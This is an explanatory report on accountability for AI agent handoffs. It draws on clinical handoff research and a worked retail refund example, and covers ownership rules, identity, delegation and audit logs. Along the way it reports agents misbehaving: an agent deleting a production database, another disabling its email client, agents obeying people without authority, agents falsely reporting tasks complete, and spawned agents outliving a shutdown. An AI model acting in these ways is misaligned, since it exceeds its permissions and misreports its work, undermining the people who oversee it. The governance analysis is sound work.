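In other studies, the effect on handoff time varied. Among those that Allen-Dicker and colleagues tabulate, one group of paediatric hospitalists cut their total handoff time from 84 minutes to 61 with a new electronic tool and written guidance, while a group of paediatric surgeons went from 20 minutes to 25 after lectures and coaching. The 2.5 minutes per patient in the nine-hospital study is a reasonable figure to plan with, unless the receiver has a very large number of patients.

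### Better handoffs, same outcomes

In one orthopaedic study, the quality of handoffs rose substantially without any visible change for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, adapted I-PASS for two trauma centres and built it into the electronic record as a template. They emailed staff to ask them to use it, sent reminders, and wrote politely to individuals who didn't. Over 18 months and 705 handoffs, eight of the nine elements they checked improved, and the improvement lasted. Rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium were about the same in the 972 patients admitted after the intervention as in the 1,012 admitted before it.

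The orthopaedic team suggests that its study was too small and that these outcomes were only a rough stand-in for preventable harm. Both explanations are plausible. The nine-hospital study paid trained nurses to review every record and order on the wards seven days a week, which the orthopaedic team could not afford. The team also acknowledges that its checks could measure whether a handoff contained each element but not whether the information was accurate.

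Some hospitals can't get the template into regular use. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of hospital physicians who adopted the I-PASS mnemonic and a written form but could not fit in the full training programme. Of those who answered a survey, 79% were satisfied with shift handoffs during the pilot, yet the group used the form only 45% of the time and dropped it when the project ended. In interviews, they complained about having to fill it in for every patient, stable or not, and about writing notes that the night staff never opened. One said it was a lot of work for "very little to no improvement in handoff". Many preferred the record system's chat function because they could see a colleague reply.

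Reviews have found mixed results. Allen-Dicker and colleagues found 42 studies of handoffs between hospital doctors, six of them randomised. Adverse events fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them, and medical errors in three of seven. Allen-Dicker and colleagues suggest that programmes work better when they combine training with changes to the system, such as a fixed time or an electronic tool. That may be right, but the evidence is largely two successful studies, the Boston pilot and the nine-hospital study, both by the developers of I-PASS. Counting significant results also treats studies too small to detect an effect as evidence against one.

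*Daily handover in surgery*, a 2024 systematic review, found 41 studies, of which 92.7% were before-and-after comparisons. New studies still use this design. In *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) audited a teaching hospital in Sudan before and after staff training to measure whether doctors followed the five parts of I-PASS.

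McCarthy and colleagues rate the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and adverse events as moderate in certainty. The study designs alone justified only a low rating, which they raised partly because the theory behind structured handoffs is strong and similar methods have worked in other fields, such as aviation. They warn that the evidence on outcomes comes almost entirely from I-PASS's developers, and that studies by others, often with stronger designs, more often found no benefit. On balance, the full programme very probably makes handoffs more complete, and it probably prevents some errors where a hospital provides the training and observation. The 30% reduction in preventable adverse events is best taken as what an enthusiastic team achieved under good conditions.

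### What carries over to AI agents

All of these studies tested people, so applying their results to agents requires inference. The case is strongest for the required contents. A compulsory field for open conditions would probably have saved the camera refund, and software can block any message that leaves such a field empty. It can therefore reach full compliance on the first day without email reminders, whereas the 32 hospitals needed months of coaching to get all five parts into two thirds of their spoken handoffs.

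This kind of compliance guarantees only that the field has been filled in. The orthopaedic staff labelled 1.6% of their patients as watchers, which Stenquist and colleagues think was too few, and they used the contingency field less over time. A language model will nearly always fill in a compulsory field, but what it writes may be a plausible guess. If the entry had been "No outstanding conditions", it would have satisfied the format and the retailer would still have lost £400.

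The bigger limitation is that structured handoffs mostly transfer information. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which commissioned the review by McCarthy and colleagues, uses a definition of handoff that also includes the transfer of authority and responsibility. Yet none of the articles in the review set out to fix confusion about who was in charge. The agency's own version of the review, *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, notes that they all gave poor communication as the problem to solve.

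In an I-PASS handoff, the illness severity, patient summary and situation awareness steps give the night doctor information. The action list also tells him which jobs are now his, and in the read-back he acknowledges them to a colleague. Neither step assigns him to the night shift, and I-PASS relies on the rota to have done that before the handoff begins.

Knowing who is responsible can matter as much as having the information. Before introducing their template, Stenquist and colleagues read 74 safety reports from the orthopaedic department. Confusion about which clinician was responsible came up in 22% of them, and inadequate handoff information in 17%. With so few reports, the difference could be due to chance. Still, the nine elements the team later measured did not include the responsible clinician's name.

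The evidence also comes from the easier kind of handoff. McCarthy and colleagues looked only at handoffs within a unit, where one shift replaces another and both doctors know the ward, its patients and its habits. They left out transfers between units, such as from the emergency department to a ward, because more reviews of those already existed. An agent's request to another department is more like a transfer between units, which brings in an entirely new team and a different kind of care. Finance does not know customer service's rules in the way that a night doctor knows what the day doctor was worried about. For transfers from the operating room to intensive care, *Handoffs and transitions in critical care*, a 2021 trial protocol, counts at least 65 studies of standardisation. The published methods share two elements, a checklist and a conversation at the bedside with both teams present.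 The checklist is easy to copy for agents, but it is harder to copy a conversation in which a receiving nurse can ask about something that isn't on the list.

#### A read-back without a commitment

When the night doctor repeats that he will hold the gentamicin if the level is high, he shows a colleague that he has understood and commits himself to doing it. *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation*, a 2026 review, describes a clinical handover as passing on legal liability along with the patient. If the doctor forgets, he may have to explain himself to the girl's parents and to the body that licenses him, whereas an AI agent has no professional duty, no licence and nothing to lose.

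Restating a message is among the things language models do best, so an agent can give an excellent read-back and still fail to act on the message. The coding agent at PocketOS could list the safety rules it had broken, but having those rules available had not stopped it from deleting the database. An agent's read-back is therefore reasonable evidence that the message arrived intact, weak evidence that the agent will act on it, and no evidence that anybody has accepted responsibility.

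A read-back would not have caught the mistake in the refund case. The payment agent would have repeated the message correctly: refund £400, faulty lens, collection booked. The refund agent would have compared this with its original message and found no discrepancy, because the original had also left out the rule. A human sender who hears her message repeated sometimes remembers what she forgot to say. An agent might also notice the omission if it were instructed to compare the read-back with the retailer's refund policy, but then the comparison with the policy would catch the mistake, and the agent could have made that comparison before sending the first message.

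The payment system would hold the payment agent to the condition if it released the money only after the courier's record showed a collection. Hospitals rarely have that option, because a nurse with a syringe can usually give a dose even if its conditions haven't been met. In this one respect, agents could be easier to make safe than clinicians.

#### Volume

The same 2026 review cites an estimate of more than 4,000 handovers a day in a typical university hospital. The retailer's 1,000 requests produce 2,000 handovers, since each involves one message to finance and one to the courier. A hospital divides its handovers among a large staff, and each one has a person at each end who might notice something odd. The retailer's handovers have nobody at either end, and one or two heads of department are responsible for all of them. The retailer could also double its volume next week without hiring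 anyone.

Errors also spread differently in agent handoffs than in clinical ones. A resident who habitually forgets contingency plans endangers his own patients, and his colleagues may notice. But if the message format agents use has no field for conditions, they will be missing from every refund handoff until somebody changes the format.

Observation and feedback are therefore worth copying, though hospitals let them lapse sooner than the mnemonic. Each month, observers at the 32 hospitals watched about ten spoken handoffs per site and read about four written ones. Someone at the retailer could read that many agent messages in half an hour and check the rest in the log if those raised a question. The sample would be too small to catch a rare failure, but a missing field would show up in the first message. Hospitals give the feedback to the resident, who remembers it on the next shift. The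 retailer would have to give it to whoever designed the link between the two agents, because correcting an agent about one refund may not affect how it handles the next.

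## Naming an owner for every action

The night doctor knows the gentamicin is his job because a rota assigned him to the ward. The retailer has no equivalent for its refunds, so its two departments could only argue about ownership after the £400 had gone. To settle ownership in advance, it needs a rule for choosing the owner, and several plausible rules give different answers.

A laboratory incident shows how many people can be candidates for owning a single action. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents that had their own email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access. One agent got into a conflict over keeping something confidential. Nobody had set up a tool for deleting emails, so the agent disabled its whole email client, without properly checking that the sensitive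 information was gone.

Whoever pressed the agent about confidentiality set this off. The agent's owner had put it in charge of an email account without giving it a way to delete a message. In the study, an owner is the person who configures an agent and can change or withdraw its permissions. The developers of OpenClaw, the open-source software the agents ran on, let agents edit their own operating instructions. The company that trained the language model influenced how the agent would weigh keeping a secret against keeping the mailbox working. The researchers had put no limits on which tools the agents could use. The stakes were low in a laboratory, but if a company's agent shut down a customer service mailbox, much the same parties might be responsible.

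### Four rules for choosing

A good owner can control the action, knows enough to judge it, and has a reason to want it done properly. It is hard to find all three in one person.

The simplest rule gives each action to whoever runs the agent that took it. This is close to how Shapira and colleagues use the word "owner", and it makes the owner someone who can control the agent. The head of customer service, for example, can rewrite the refund agent's instructions or switch it off the same day. But she can't see what happens in finance's systems, and if the retailer judges her on how quickly customers get their money, a refund paid too early may count in her favour. The rule fails when one team's agent hands work to another's. Finance runs the payment agent, so finance would own the camera payment, even though nobody there had heard of the condition the payment broke. The rule also works badly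 in a company where one technical team runs every agent, because that team would own refunds, job offers and press releases.

Alternatively, the owner could be whoever owns the business outcome, meaning the person who would have answered for the result if employees had done the work. That person knows what a correct refund looks like and has to explain the losses. But she often lacks control over the agent, because she may have no access to its settings. The rule also fails when two departments, each doing its job, want different outcomes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example close to the retailer's, in which a customer support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount.

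There is a good case for giving the action to whoever owns the system acted upon, because they can block it. Finance can make its payment system refuse any payment, whichever agent requests it. Railway could have stopped the PocketOS deletion this way too. But a system's owner sees a valid request without the reason for it, and tends to be too cautious. The head of payments hears about every wrong payment and rarely about a slow one, so the easy choice is to refuse. The rule becomes unworkable between companies. Railway can't own every deletion that its customers' agents request, and it could not have told a family at a rental counter what had happened to their booking.

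The last candidate is whoever made the request. The requester knows best what the request was for, but her control usually ends once she sends it, and her incentive is to get what she asked for. In a chain of agents, the requester is often another agent, so the company has to work back until it reaches a person. In the refund case that person is the customer, who can hardly own the retailer's payments. An agent may also obey someone with no authority over it, as some agents did in Shapira and colleagues' study. Making the requester the owner works best when an employee asks an assistant agent to do something in the employee's own name, such as booking a train. The employee then also owns the outcome and usually runs the agent.

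The person responsible for the business outcome should probably own the action by default. Knowledge and incentive come with a person's job and are hard to move, but a company can give someone control by changing a few permissions. The system's owner can still refuse an action, and whoever runs the agent must switch it off when the accountable owner says so. If two departments share an outcome, the most junior manager with authority over both should own the action. This recommendation is based on how companies work, not on experiments, and a firm with one department and one agent can use any of the four rules.

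### The refund, action by action

Suppose the retailer has a head of payments in finance, a returns manager who works for the head of customer service, and an operations director above both departments. The default then gives these owners.

| Type of action | Accountable owner | Deputy | Who can stop it | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a claim | Head of customer service | Returns manager | Owner or deputy | Returns team reopens the claim and contacts the customer |
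| Deciding that payment is due | Head of customer service | Returns manager | Owner, deputy or head of payments | Returns team recovers the goods or the money |
| Sending the money | Head of payments | Senior payments officer | Owner or deputy | Payments team corrects the amount or the account |
| Arranging the collection | Head of customer service | Returns manager | Owner or deputy | Returns team books another collection |
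| Changing what the two agents tell each other | Operations director | Systems manager | Owner, deputy or either head of department | Engineers who built the link |

The head of customer service answers for the camera payment, because the money went out before it was due. Finance's agent released it, but the condition was hers and finance had no way of knowing about it. If the £400 had gone to the wrong bank account, the head of payments would answer instead.

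The operations director owns the link between the agents because neither department can add a required field to the message without the other's cooperation. So when a missing field causes five wrong refunds a day, the head of customer service has to correct each refund, and the operations director has to stop the errors from recurring.

The table doesn't fix anyone's incentives, but the retailer could do so by charging unreturned goods to customer service's budget. If five items a day went unreturned and each cost as much as the camera, the charge would be about £730,000 a year, which should be large enough for her to take the problem seriously.

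A deputy takes over only when the owner is away or has explicitly handed over. If both were on duty at once, each could leave a problem to the other, as the pairs of doctors in Houston may have done.

Each row is a type of action, so five rows cover 1,000 requests a day. But an agent picks its own steps and may do something nobody listed. The refund agent might, for instance, offer an annoyed customer a £50 voucher. No row covers vouchers, so nobody owns them. The safest policy is to withhold permission for an action until somebody owns it, though the retailer will sometimes miss a good idea.

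### Owners who leave and agents that stay

In March the head of customer service takes a job elsewhere. The refund agent keeps running as before, so nothing prompts anyone to ask who owns it now. Its alerts still go to her old inbox, just as the scan results went to the trainee who had left.

Assigning ownership to a post helps if somebody keeps the record of who holds it up to date. The retailer could connect its list of owners to its staff records, so that when an owner resigns, their manager automatically becomes the owner until a successor accepts the job. It could also make every agent's permissions expire after, say, six months unless the owner renews them. A useful agent may then stop working because somebody ignored a reminder, but that failure is at least noticeable.

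Agents can also outlive their projects. IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for agents that multiply without central management. It recommends that an organisation issue and track every agent's identity from one system, so that it can remove those it no longer needs. A leftover credential is still dangerous after its agent is gone, because another agent may find and use it, as happened with the token at PocketOS.

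People can also lose track of agents that other agents started. Reid and colleagues describe a case where somebody shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it launched keep running, invisible and ungoverned. They suggest passing the shutdown signal down to every agent the supervisor started, giving each one a time limit after which it stops by itself, and capping how many can run at once. The time limit is the most useful measure when nobody remembers that the agents exist.

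### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's framework is non-binding guidance. IMDA published the original in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. Both versions say that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. The January version said only that a link between agents and people "may need" to exist, whereas the May version recommends tying each agent to a department, a person who uses it or another agent that supervises it.

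Even the firmer wording doesn't require a named owner. A supervising agent can't be held accountable, and the refund dispute began with two departments that each thought the other was in charge.

The framework also suggests how to divide responsibilities within an organisation. Senior leaders set the goals for agents, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the policies and report problems. These roles cover the life of an agent quite well, but none of them includes responsibility for a refund, so each group at the retailer could have done its part and the camera would still be missing.

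An example from PwC Singapore, which IMDA includes in version 1.5, gets closer. The firm uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms a legitimate business need and stays accountable for responsible use and proper human oversight. Technology risk staff advise on controls, another team builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. This is essentially ownership by business outcome, with the other teams in supporting roles. It is an easier case than the retailer's, though, because a bad draft does no harm until somebody uses it, whereas a payment takes effect at once.

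In their study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues make a better case for naming people in advance. They point out that some harms result from many reasonable actions with no decisive step, so an investigator may never find a culprit in the logs. If a role is already accountable, such as the system owner or whoever has authority to approve, the organisation knows who must act without finding a culprit. They would also link each agent's identity to a named person who oversees its configuration and behaviour. Each agent would then have an owner, but the refund passed through two agents, so the retailer would still need its table of actions.

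### Named individuals in British finance

Since March 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has required every senior manager at a bank to have a written statement of what he or she is responsible for. The regime later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against the manager, but they have to show that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. Parliament had originally required managers to prove that they took reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement before it took effect.

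One case under the regime involved a system that another company had built. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by Sabis, a company in the same group, and many of them could not get into their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised Sabis properly, including getting enough assurance that Sabis was ready. TSB had already paid fines of £48.65 million. The regulators therefore penalised both the firm and the individual, and they did not blame him for every fault in the software.

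It is hard to tell whether the regime makes banks safer. The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, and a large majority of the firms it surveyed said that behaviour had improved. But firms have a reason to give their supervisor a favourable answer, and a survey of opinions can't establish whether fewer customers were harmed.

The regime's practical rules for when a senior manager leaves would suit agents too. Banks have to take reasonable steps to give the incoming manager the information the job requires. A stand-in can cover a temporary or unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without the regulators' approval. Firms have often needed longer to find a permanent replacement and get them approved, so in July 2025 the regulators proposed that firms would only have to submit an application within the 12 weeks, and the stand-in could continue until the regulators decided. At the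 same time, the Treasury consulted on wider changes aimed at halving the regime's burden on firms.

The retailer could copy the reasonable-steps standard. Punishing the head of customer service over one camera would be absurd, but the retailer could fairly ask what she did once she knew that about five refunds a day were going wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming an owner can also make things worse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She found that a person can be held responsible despite having little control over what the system did. That person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

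This could happen at the retailer. The head of customer service has signed a document making her accountable for 1,000 decisions a day. She didn't build the software, the vendor may change the model it runs on, and a department she doesn't run handles half of each refund. After a bad week, the retailer dismisses her and announces that it has dealt with the problem. Nobody changes the message between the two agents, so her successor inherits five wrong refunds a day. This can happen without anyone intending it, because her name is in the table and blaming her is quicker than investigating.

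Over time, experienced managers may learn to refuse such roles, and the company may then give them to junior staff who are not in a position to refuse.

Adding a human approver can create the same problem. An article in Tech Policy Press about AI that discriminates against job applicants points out that a log records approval as a human decision but doesn't record whether approving was the only practical option. The article calls this "agency without authority". It adds that an institution can instead claim that the system acted alone when that suits it.

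People may readily accept that second story. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged who had caused a harmful outcome. Participants mostly held the human responsible when the human set both the goal and the means, but they attributed more of the causal responsibility to the AI when the human set only the goal and the AI chose the means. The refund agent also chooses the means to a goal set by a human. In Boston Consulting Group research described by Fortune (2026), nearly a third of managers in the US, Canada and the European Union presented AI as a teammate or employee, and staff were more likely to blame these AI "employees" for mistakes at work.

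These findings suggest that leaving the owner's name blank would not protect people from unfair blame. The blame might fall on the agent, which can't repair anything, or on the nearest employee. The findings don't refute Elish, since judging causes in an experiment is different from deciding whom to dismiss. But her argument, though very strong against naming an owner and doing nothing more, is weaker when the owner is also given the means to do the job.

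### What an owner must have

An owner first needs the authority to intervene. Reid and colleagues say a reviewer must be able to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools, pause a workflow, undo pending actions, and switch to manual working. They warn that without these powers, people can approve actions but can't meaningfully intervene. The head of customer service would need at least the power to pause refund payments, including those made by finance's agent, without first getting finance to agree.

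Agents act so quickly that people have to exercise much of this authority beforehand. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, does this for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential that sets which employee records it can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total for the bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The retailer's equivalent would be a rule in the payment system that holds each refund until the courier's record shows a collection. Only the head of customer service could waive that rule.

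She also needs information from sources besides the agent. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues studied, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The refund agent might likewise report a successful refund on the day the driver found nobody at home. The courier's record is better evidence, but no one at the retailer currently reads it. Shapira and colleagues also judged that their agents couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and they should defer to their owner, so an owner who waits for the agent to ask for help may wait too long.

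She also needs enough time to do the work. Reading every request would take 50 hours a day, so a company that made her accountable on that basis would be setting her up to fail. If the company used the courier's record to pick out failed collections, and about five refunds a day needed attention at 15 minutes each, she or the returns manager could do the work in an hour and a quarter. IMDA suggests tracking how often human reviewers reject or change what agents propose and how long they take, because very few rejections or very fast approvals may mean that the reviewers have stopped looking. A company can also use these figures as evidence that it has given the reviewer too much work.

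The deputy needs the same powers as the owner, set up in advance. A returns manager who has to request access on the morning of a crisis can't step in when needed. Owners take holidays and fall ill, and an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day will handle 10,000 during a two-week absence, even if it runs only on weekdays.

A company can turn these conditions into a rule for assigning ownership. The prospective owner checks them before accepting, and if one is missing, ownership stays with the manager who could have provided it. If the operations director won't let the head of customer service pause payments, the operations director owns the payments. This gives the person with the budget and authority a reason to hand over both, and makes it harder for the company to shift blame down to someone who couldn't have prevented the harm.

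### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove mathematically in *The Accountability Horizon* that in certain groups of humans and AI agents, no way of dividing responsibility between individuals can meet four conditions at once. This result seems to threaten the whole approach of naming an owner for every action.

- Attributability: anyone who bears responsibility for an outcome must have had some causal effect on it.
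- Foreseeability: nobody's share of responsibility can exceed their ability to foresee the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member of the group must have a share above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent, so that each member's behaviour eventually affects its own later inputs. It also assumes that the loop settles into a stable state and that an AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would want and what the agent does independently.

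The proof starts from two measures of an agent's autonomy, each running from 0 to 1: how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two for each AI agent in the loop and call the lowest result A. They argue that no member can foresee the loop's outcome better than 1 − A, because every prediction has to pass through at least one agent that is partly unpredictable. The foreseeability condition then limits each member's share to 1 − A, so the shares in a loop of n members add up to at most n(1 − A). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

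With three members, the limit is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, so the total is 0.9 and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga get this result for a hypothetical trading system, while their example of AI support for doctors is far below the limit, at 0.175. They argue that above the limit, more auditing can't help unless it makes the agents less autonomous. They checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but say this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

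The theorem doesn't apply to the camera refund, because the work ran one way, from the refund agent to the payment agent to the bank. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that one-way arrangements can always satisfy the conditions, however autonomous the agents are. Human review, though meant as a safeguard, could make the theorem apply to the retailer. If an employee rejected a refund and the agent rewrote the request until she approved it, they would form a two-member loop, with a limit of only 0.5. Tibebu and Shemtaga advise against letting agents adapt to a reviewer's responses while the decision is still open.

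The foreseeability condition also seems to assign too little responsibility for rare accidents. Tibebu and Shemtaga define a person's foresight of an outcome as the probability of that outcome, given what the person did and knew. About one refund in 200 goes wrong, so the head of customer service's foresight of a wrong refund is roughly 0.005, even though she knows that some will occur. If the head of payments and the two agents have the same figure, the four of them could bear only 2% of the responsibility between them, even if the agents had no autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their limit only by assuming that the foresight of everyone involved adds up to at least 1, which seems wrong for rare accidents. Most people would say that someone who knowingly runs a one-in-200 risk every few minutes is responsible for the accidents that result.

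Even where the conditions can hold, they don't guarantee a human owner. Shares of responsibility go to AI agents as well as people, so in a loop of one doctor and two agents with equal foresight, the agents could bear two thirds of it.

Assigning an owner in advance differs from dividing responsibility for a past event. The accountable owner takes on duties to explain the agent's actions, stop them and repair their effects, and she can have those duties in full even if she didn't foresee a particular refund. Similarly, an employer can be legally liable for an employee's negligence without having done anything wrong, and nobody needs to calculate how well the employer foresaw it.

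Tibebu and Shemtaga show that naming a single human overseer can satisfy non-vacuity and completeness, but breaks the other two conditions if the overseer has no causal effect on the outcome. That overseer has responsibility without influence or foresight, which is very nearly a mathematical version of Elish's moral crumple zone. An owner who can switch the agent off does affect the outcome, so this result doesn't apply to her. The theorem doesn't apply either, because its proof depends on an outcome that nobody outside the loop can influence. Her share of responsibility might still be larger than her foresight, and a company that punished her in proportion to that share would be treating her unfairly. But the company can still expect her to ring the customer, pause the payments and get the camera back.

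## Tracing an action back to its owner

The retailer's table lists an owner for each type of action, but someone still has to work out which action went wrong and which agent took it. The accountant who notices the missing camera starts with the payment system's log. Its one line for the refund shows that an account called "payments-service" sent £400 to the customer's card. This is a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. The payment agent, two older scripts and an engineer who corrects failed payments by hand all use it.

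Sharing an account like this used to be fairly harmless, because each script did only one thing and people could usually guess which one had acted. With agents, according to Reid and colleagues, it is one way a company can end up able to identify the agent at fault but not the person who answers for it. The same happens when one agent serves several people and nobody records who each task was for, or when an agent has its own identity but no record links it to a person. Agents that borrow an employee's login cause similar trouble. Services often log such an agent's request exactly as they would log one from the employee, according to South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards.

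The accountant has to make two separate searches. Causal attribution means finding which agent or step produced an outcome. In this case, it was the message that left out the rule about collection. Principal attribution means finding which person or organisation authorised the agent that acted. Either search can succeed without the other. A full transcript of the agents' messages would show him where the rule was left out, but not who gave the refund agent its powers. He could learn that from a complete record of permissions, which wouldn't help him find the message.

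### One refund, link by link

Principal attribution depends mostly on setting up the right records beforehand. For the camera refund, a chain of records links the payment back to a person.

The chain starts with a separate identity for each instance, or running copy, of an agent. The retailer may run 20 copies of the refund agent on a busy day, and if one is working from outdated instructions, a log that records only "refund agent" won't show which one. A technology called SPIFFE can issue each running program a short-lived cryptographic identity document that renews automatically, so nobody has to leave a permanent key in a file, where an agent might find it, as one did at PocketOS. South would add the model and its version to the identity. The log would then show whether the wrong refunds began on the day the vendor changed the model.

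Each identity also needs a named owner. Many companies already use the SCIM standard to create, change and delete staff accounts across their systems. South describes an experimental extension to SCIM that would give agents the same kind of account record, with owners and group memberships. The agent's owner may not own the action, so the log also has to include the type of action for the accountant to look up in the retailer's table.

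The next item is a permission that identifies the person the agent acts for. Many websites and apps use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. South wants an agent's token to identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) had already proposed such a credential, containing the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, information about the user, and cryptographic signatures. The refund agent is an awkward case because it works for a whole department, and South knows of no popular protocol for agents that serve a group. The retailer could name the head of customer service in the token, since she granted the permission.

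#### A narrower permission at each step

Delegation means giving another agent or person a task and some authority to carry it out. An agent that delegates should pass on only the authority the task needs. For example, the refund agent might have permission to request refunds of up to £500 on any order. When it asks the payment agent to refund the camera, it should pass on permission only for one £400 refund on that order. This limits the damage to £400 if something then goes wrong at the payment agent's end.

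South describes two ways to narrow a token's permissions. The refund agent can ask a central server for a narrower token, which keeps control in one place and makes the token easier to cancel, but adds a delay to every request. Or it can use a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder add restrictions without contacting the server. Later holders cannot remove those restrictions. This second method is faster and suits networks with no central server, but a token is harder to cancel once copies of it have spread.

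A policy restriction helps only if the token issued under the policy includes it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a token that permits sending mail. The mail service would also accept the token if the agent sent the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang require that E, the set of effects the tokens and checks allow, be a subset of P, the set of effects the policy permits, with both sets described in the same terms.

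The camera refund breaks this condition. The retailer's policy permits paying £400 on the order only after the courier has the goods. A token for "£400 on this order" also allows payment before collection, so that early payment is in E but not in P. Limiting the token to that amount and order would not have prevented the loss, because the token also needed to restrict when the payment could be made.

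#### Checking again before the money moves

A permission that is valid when an agent starts a task can be out of date by the time it finishes. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, realises during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. They recommend a fresh check at every privileged action, meaning one that needs special permission, and especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry.

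Two days pass between the customer's refund request and the courier's visit. In that time the customer might withdraw the claim, or the head of customer service might pause all refunds. A check just before payment would catch both.

The check also has to cover what has already happened, which a token can't show by itself. Suppose the payment system is slow to reply and the refund agent tries again. A script would resend the identical request, and the payment system could recognise the reference number and ignore the duplicate. An agent may replan and request two refunds of £200 instead, neither of which would match the original request. Zhou and Zhang cite this kind of replanning as a reason the usual protections against duplicates are not enough for agents. They suggest that the system check a shared limit and reserve part of it before each action, in a single indivisible step. If the first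 attempt had reserved the full £400 for the camera order, nothing would be left for the two smaller refunds.

*Provable Authority* (October 2026) combines several of these ideas in one protocol. Before an agent commits to a transaction, the protocol looks up the agent's authority in the same record that covers human staff, checks that the evidence is recent, reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit, and only then issues a single-use credential. This is close to what the retailer needs, provided somebody enters "goods collected" as a condition.

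#### A log entry that joins the records

An ordinary log records the effects of an agent's actions. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) argues that investigators also need to know why the agent had the authority to act, and that this information is usually in prompts and working memory that the system discards when the task ends. Solozobov proposes that each agent record the task it received, the limits it was working under, the checks it made and whatever it delegated, with reference numbers linking each request to the one before it.

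Here is how the camera refund might look in the log, first with the shared account and then with the whole chain in place.

| | Shared service account | Full chain |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund, £400 | Refund, £400, on the camera order |
| Acting agent | "payments-service" | Payment agent, instance 3, with its model version |
| Agent's owner | None recorded | Head of payments |
| Requested by | None recorded | Refund agent, instance 12, with the request number |
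| On whose authority | None recorded | Head of customer service |
| Limits | Any payment | This order, £400, once, after collection |
| Check at payment | Account is valid | Courier's record shows no collection |
| Result | Paid | Held |

The payment system should write this entry, because an agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. Solozobov warns that a model's stated reasons can include constraints that didn't affect its actions, so he wants those reasons backed by checks that ordinary software runs.

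He lists six kinds of evidence that an investigator needs. He judges that a system of fixed rules produces five of them without extra equipment, while a system of several agents produces none. His proposed improvements would make four of the six partly available. These are one researcher's ratings, not based on data from real systems, and they count only what a system produces by default. A payment is also easier to trace than most actions because it has an amount, a time and a recipient.

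The chain breaks if the agent works through a web browser. An agent that logs in to finance's website and clicks the refund button looks almost exactly like the employee whose login it uses, and the token checks never happen. The retailer would do better to have its agents use the payment system's programming interface, even if the website is quicker to set up.

### An agent that lends its authority

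In the confused deputy problem, an agent without permission to take an action asks an agent with permission to take it, and the second agent complies. The problem is older than AI and affects many kinds of software. Reid and colleagues think agents built on language models are particularly prone to it, because developers generally don't train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. In a variant, the agent without permission launches a new agent that has permission.

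The camera refund is a mild case. The refund agent could not send money and had no authority to ask for a payment before collection. The payment agent confirmed that the request came from the retailer's own refund agent and treated that as enough. But permission to contact an agent is different from permission to make a particular request, and one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey distinguishes between the two.

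The remedy is to check each request against the permissions of whoever made it, as well as those of the agent carrying it out. The payment agent is allowed to pay any refund, so checking only its permissions will never block one. Checking the refund agent's narrower permission would have blocked the refund until the courier had the camera.

An agent can also mistake information for authority. Suppose the customer writes, "The driver has already been, please pay me today." The agent may reasonably respond by checking the courier's record, but it should not treat the message as proof of collection, much less as permission to skip the rule. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which decisions each source of information may influence. At the retailer, the courier's record could establish that a condition has been met, but only the head of customer service could waive it.

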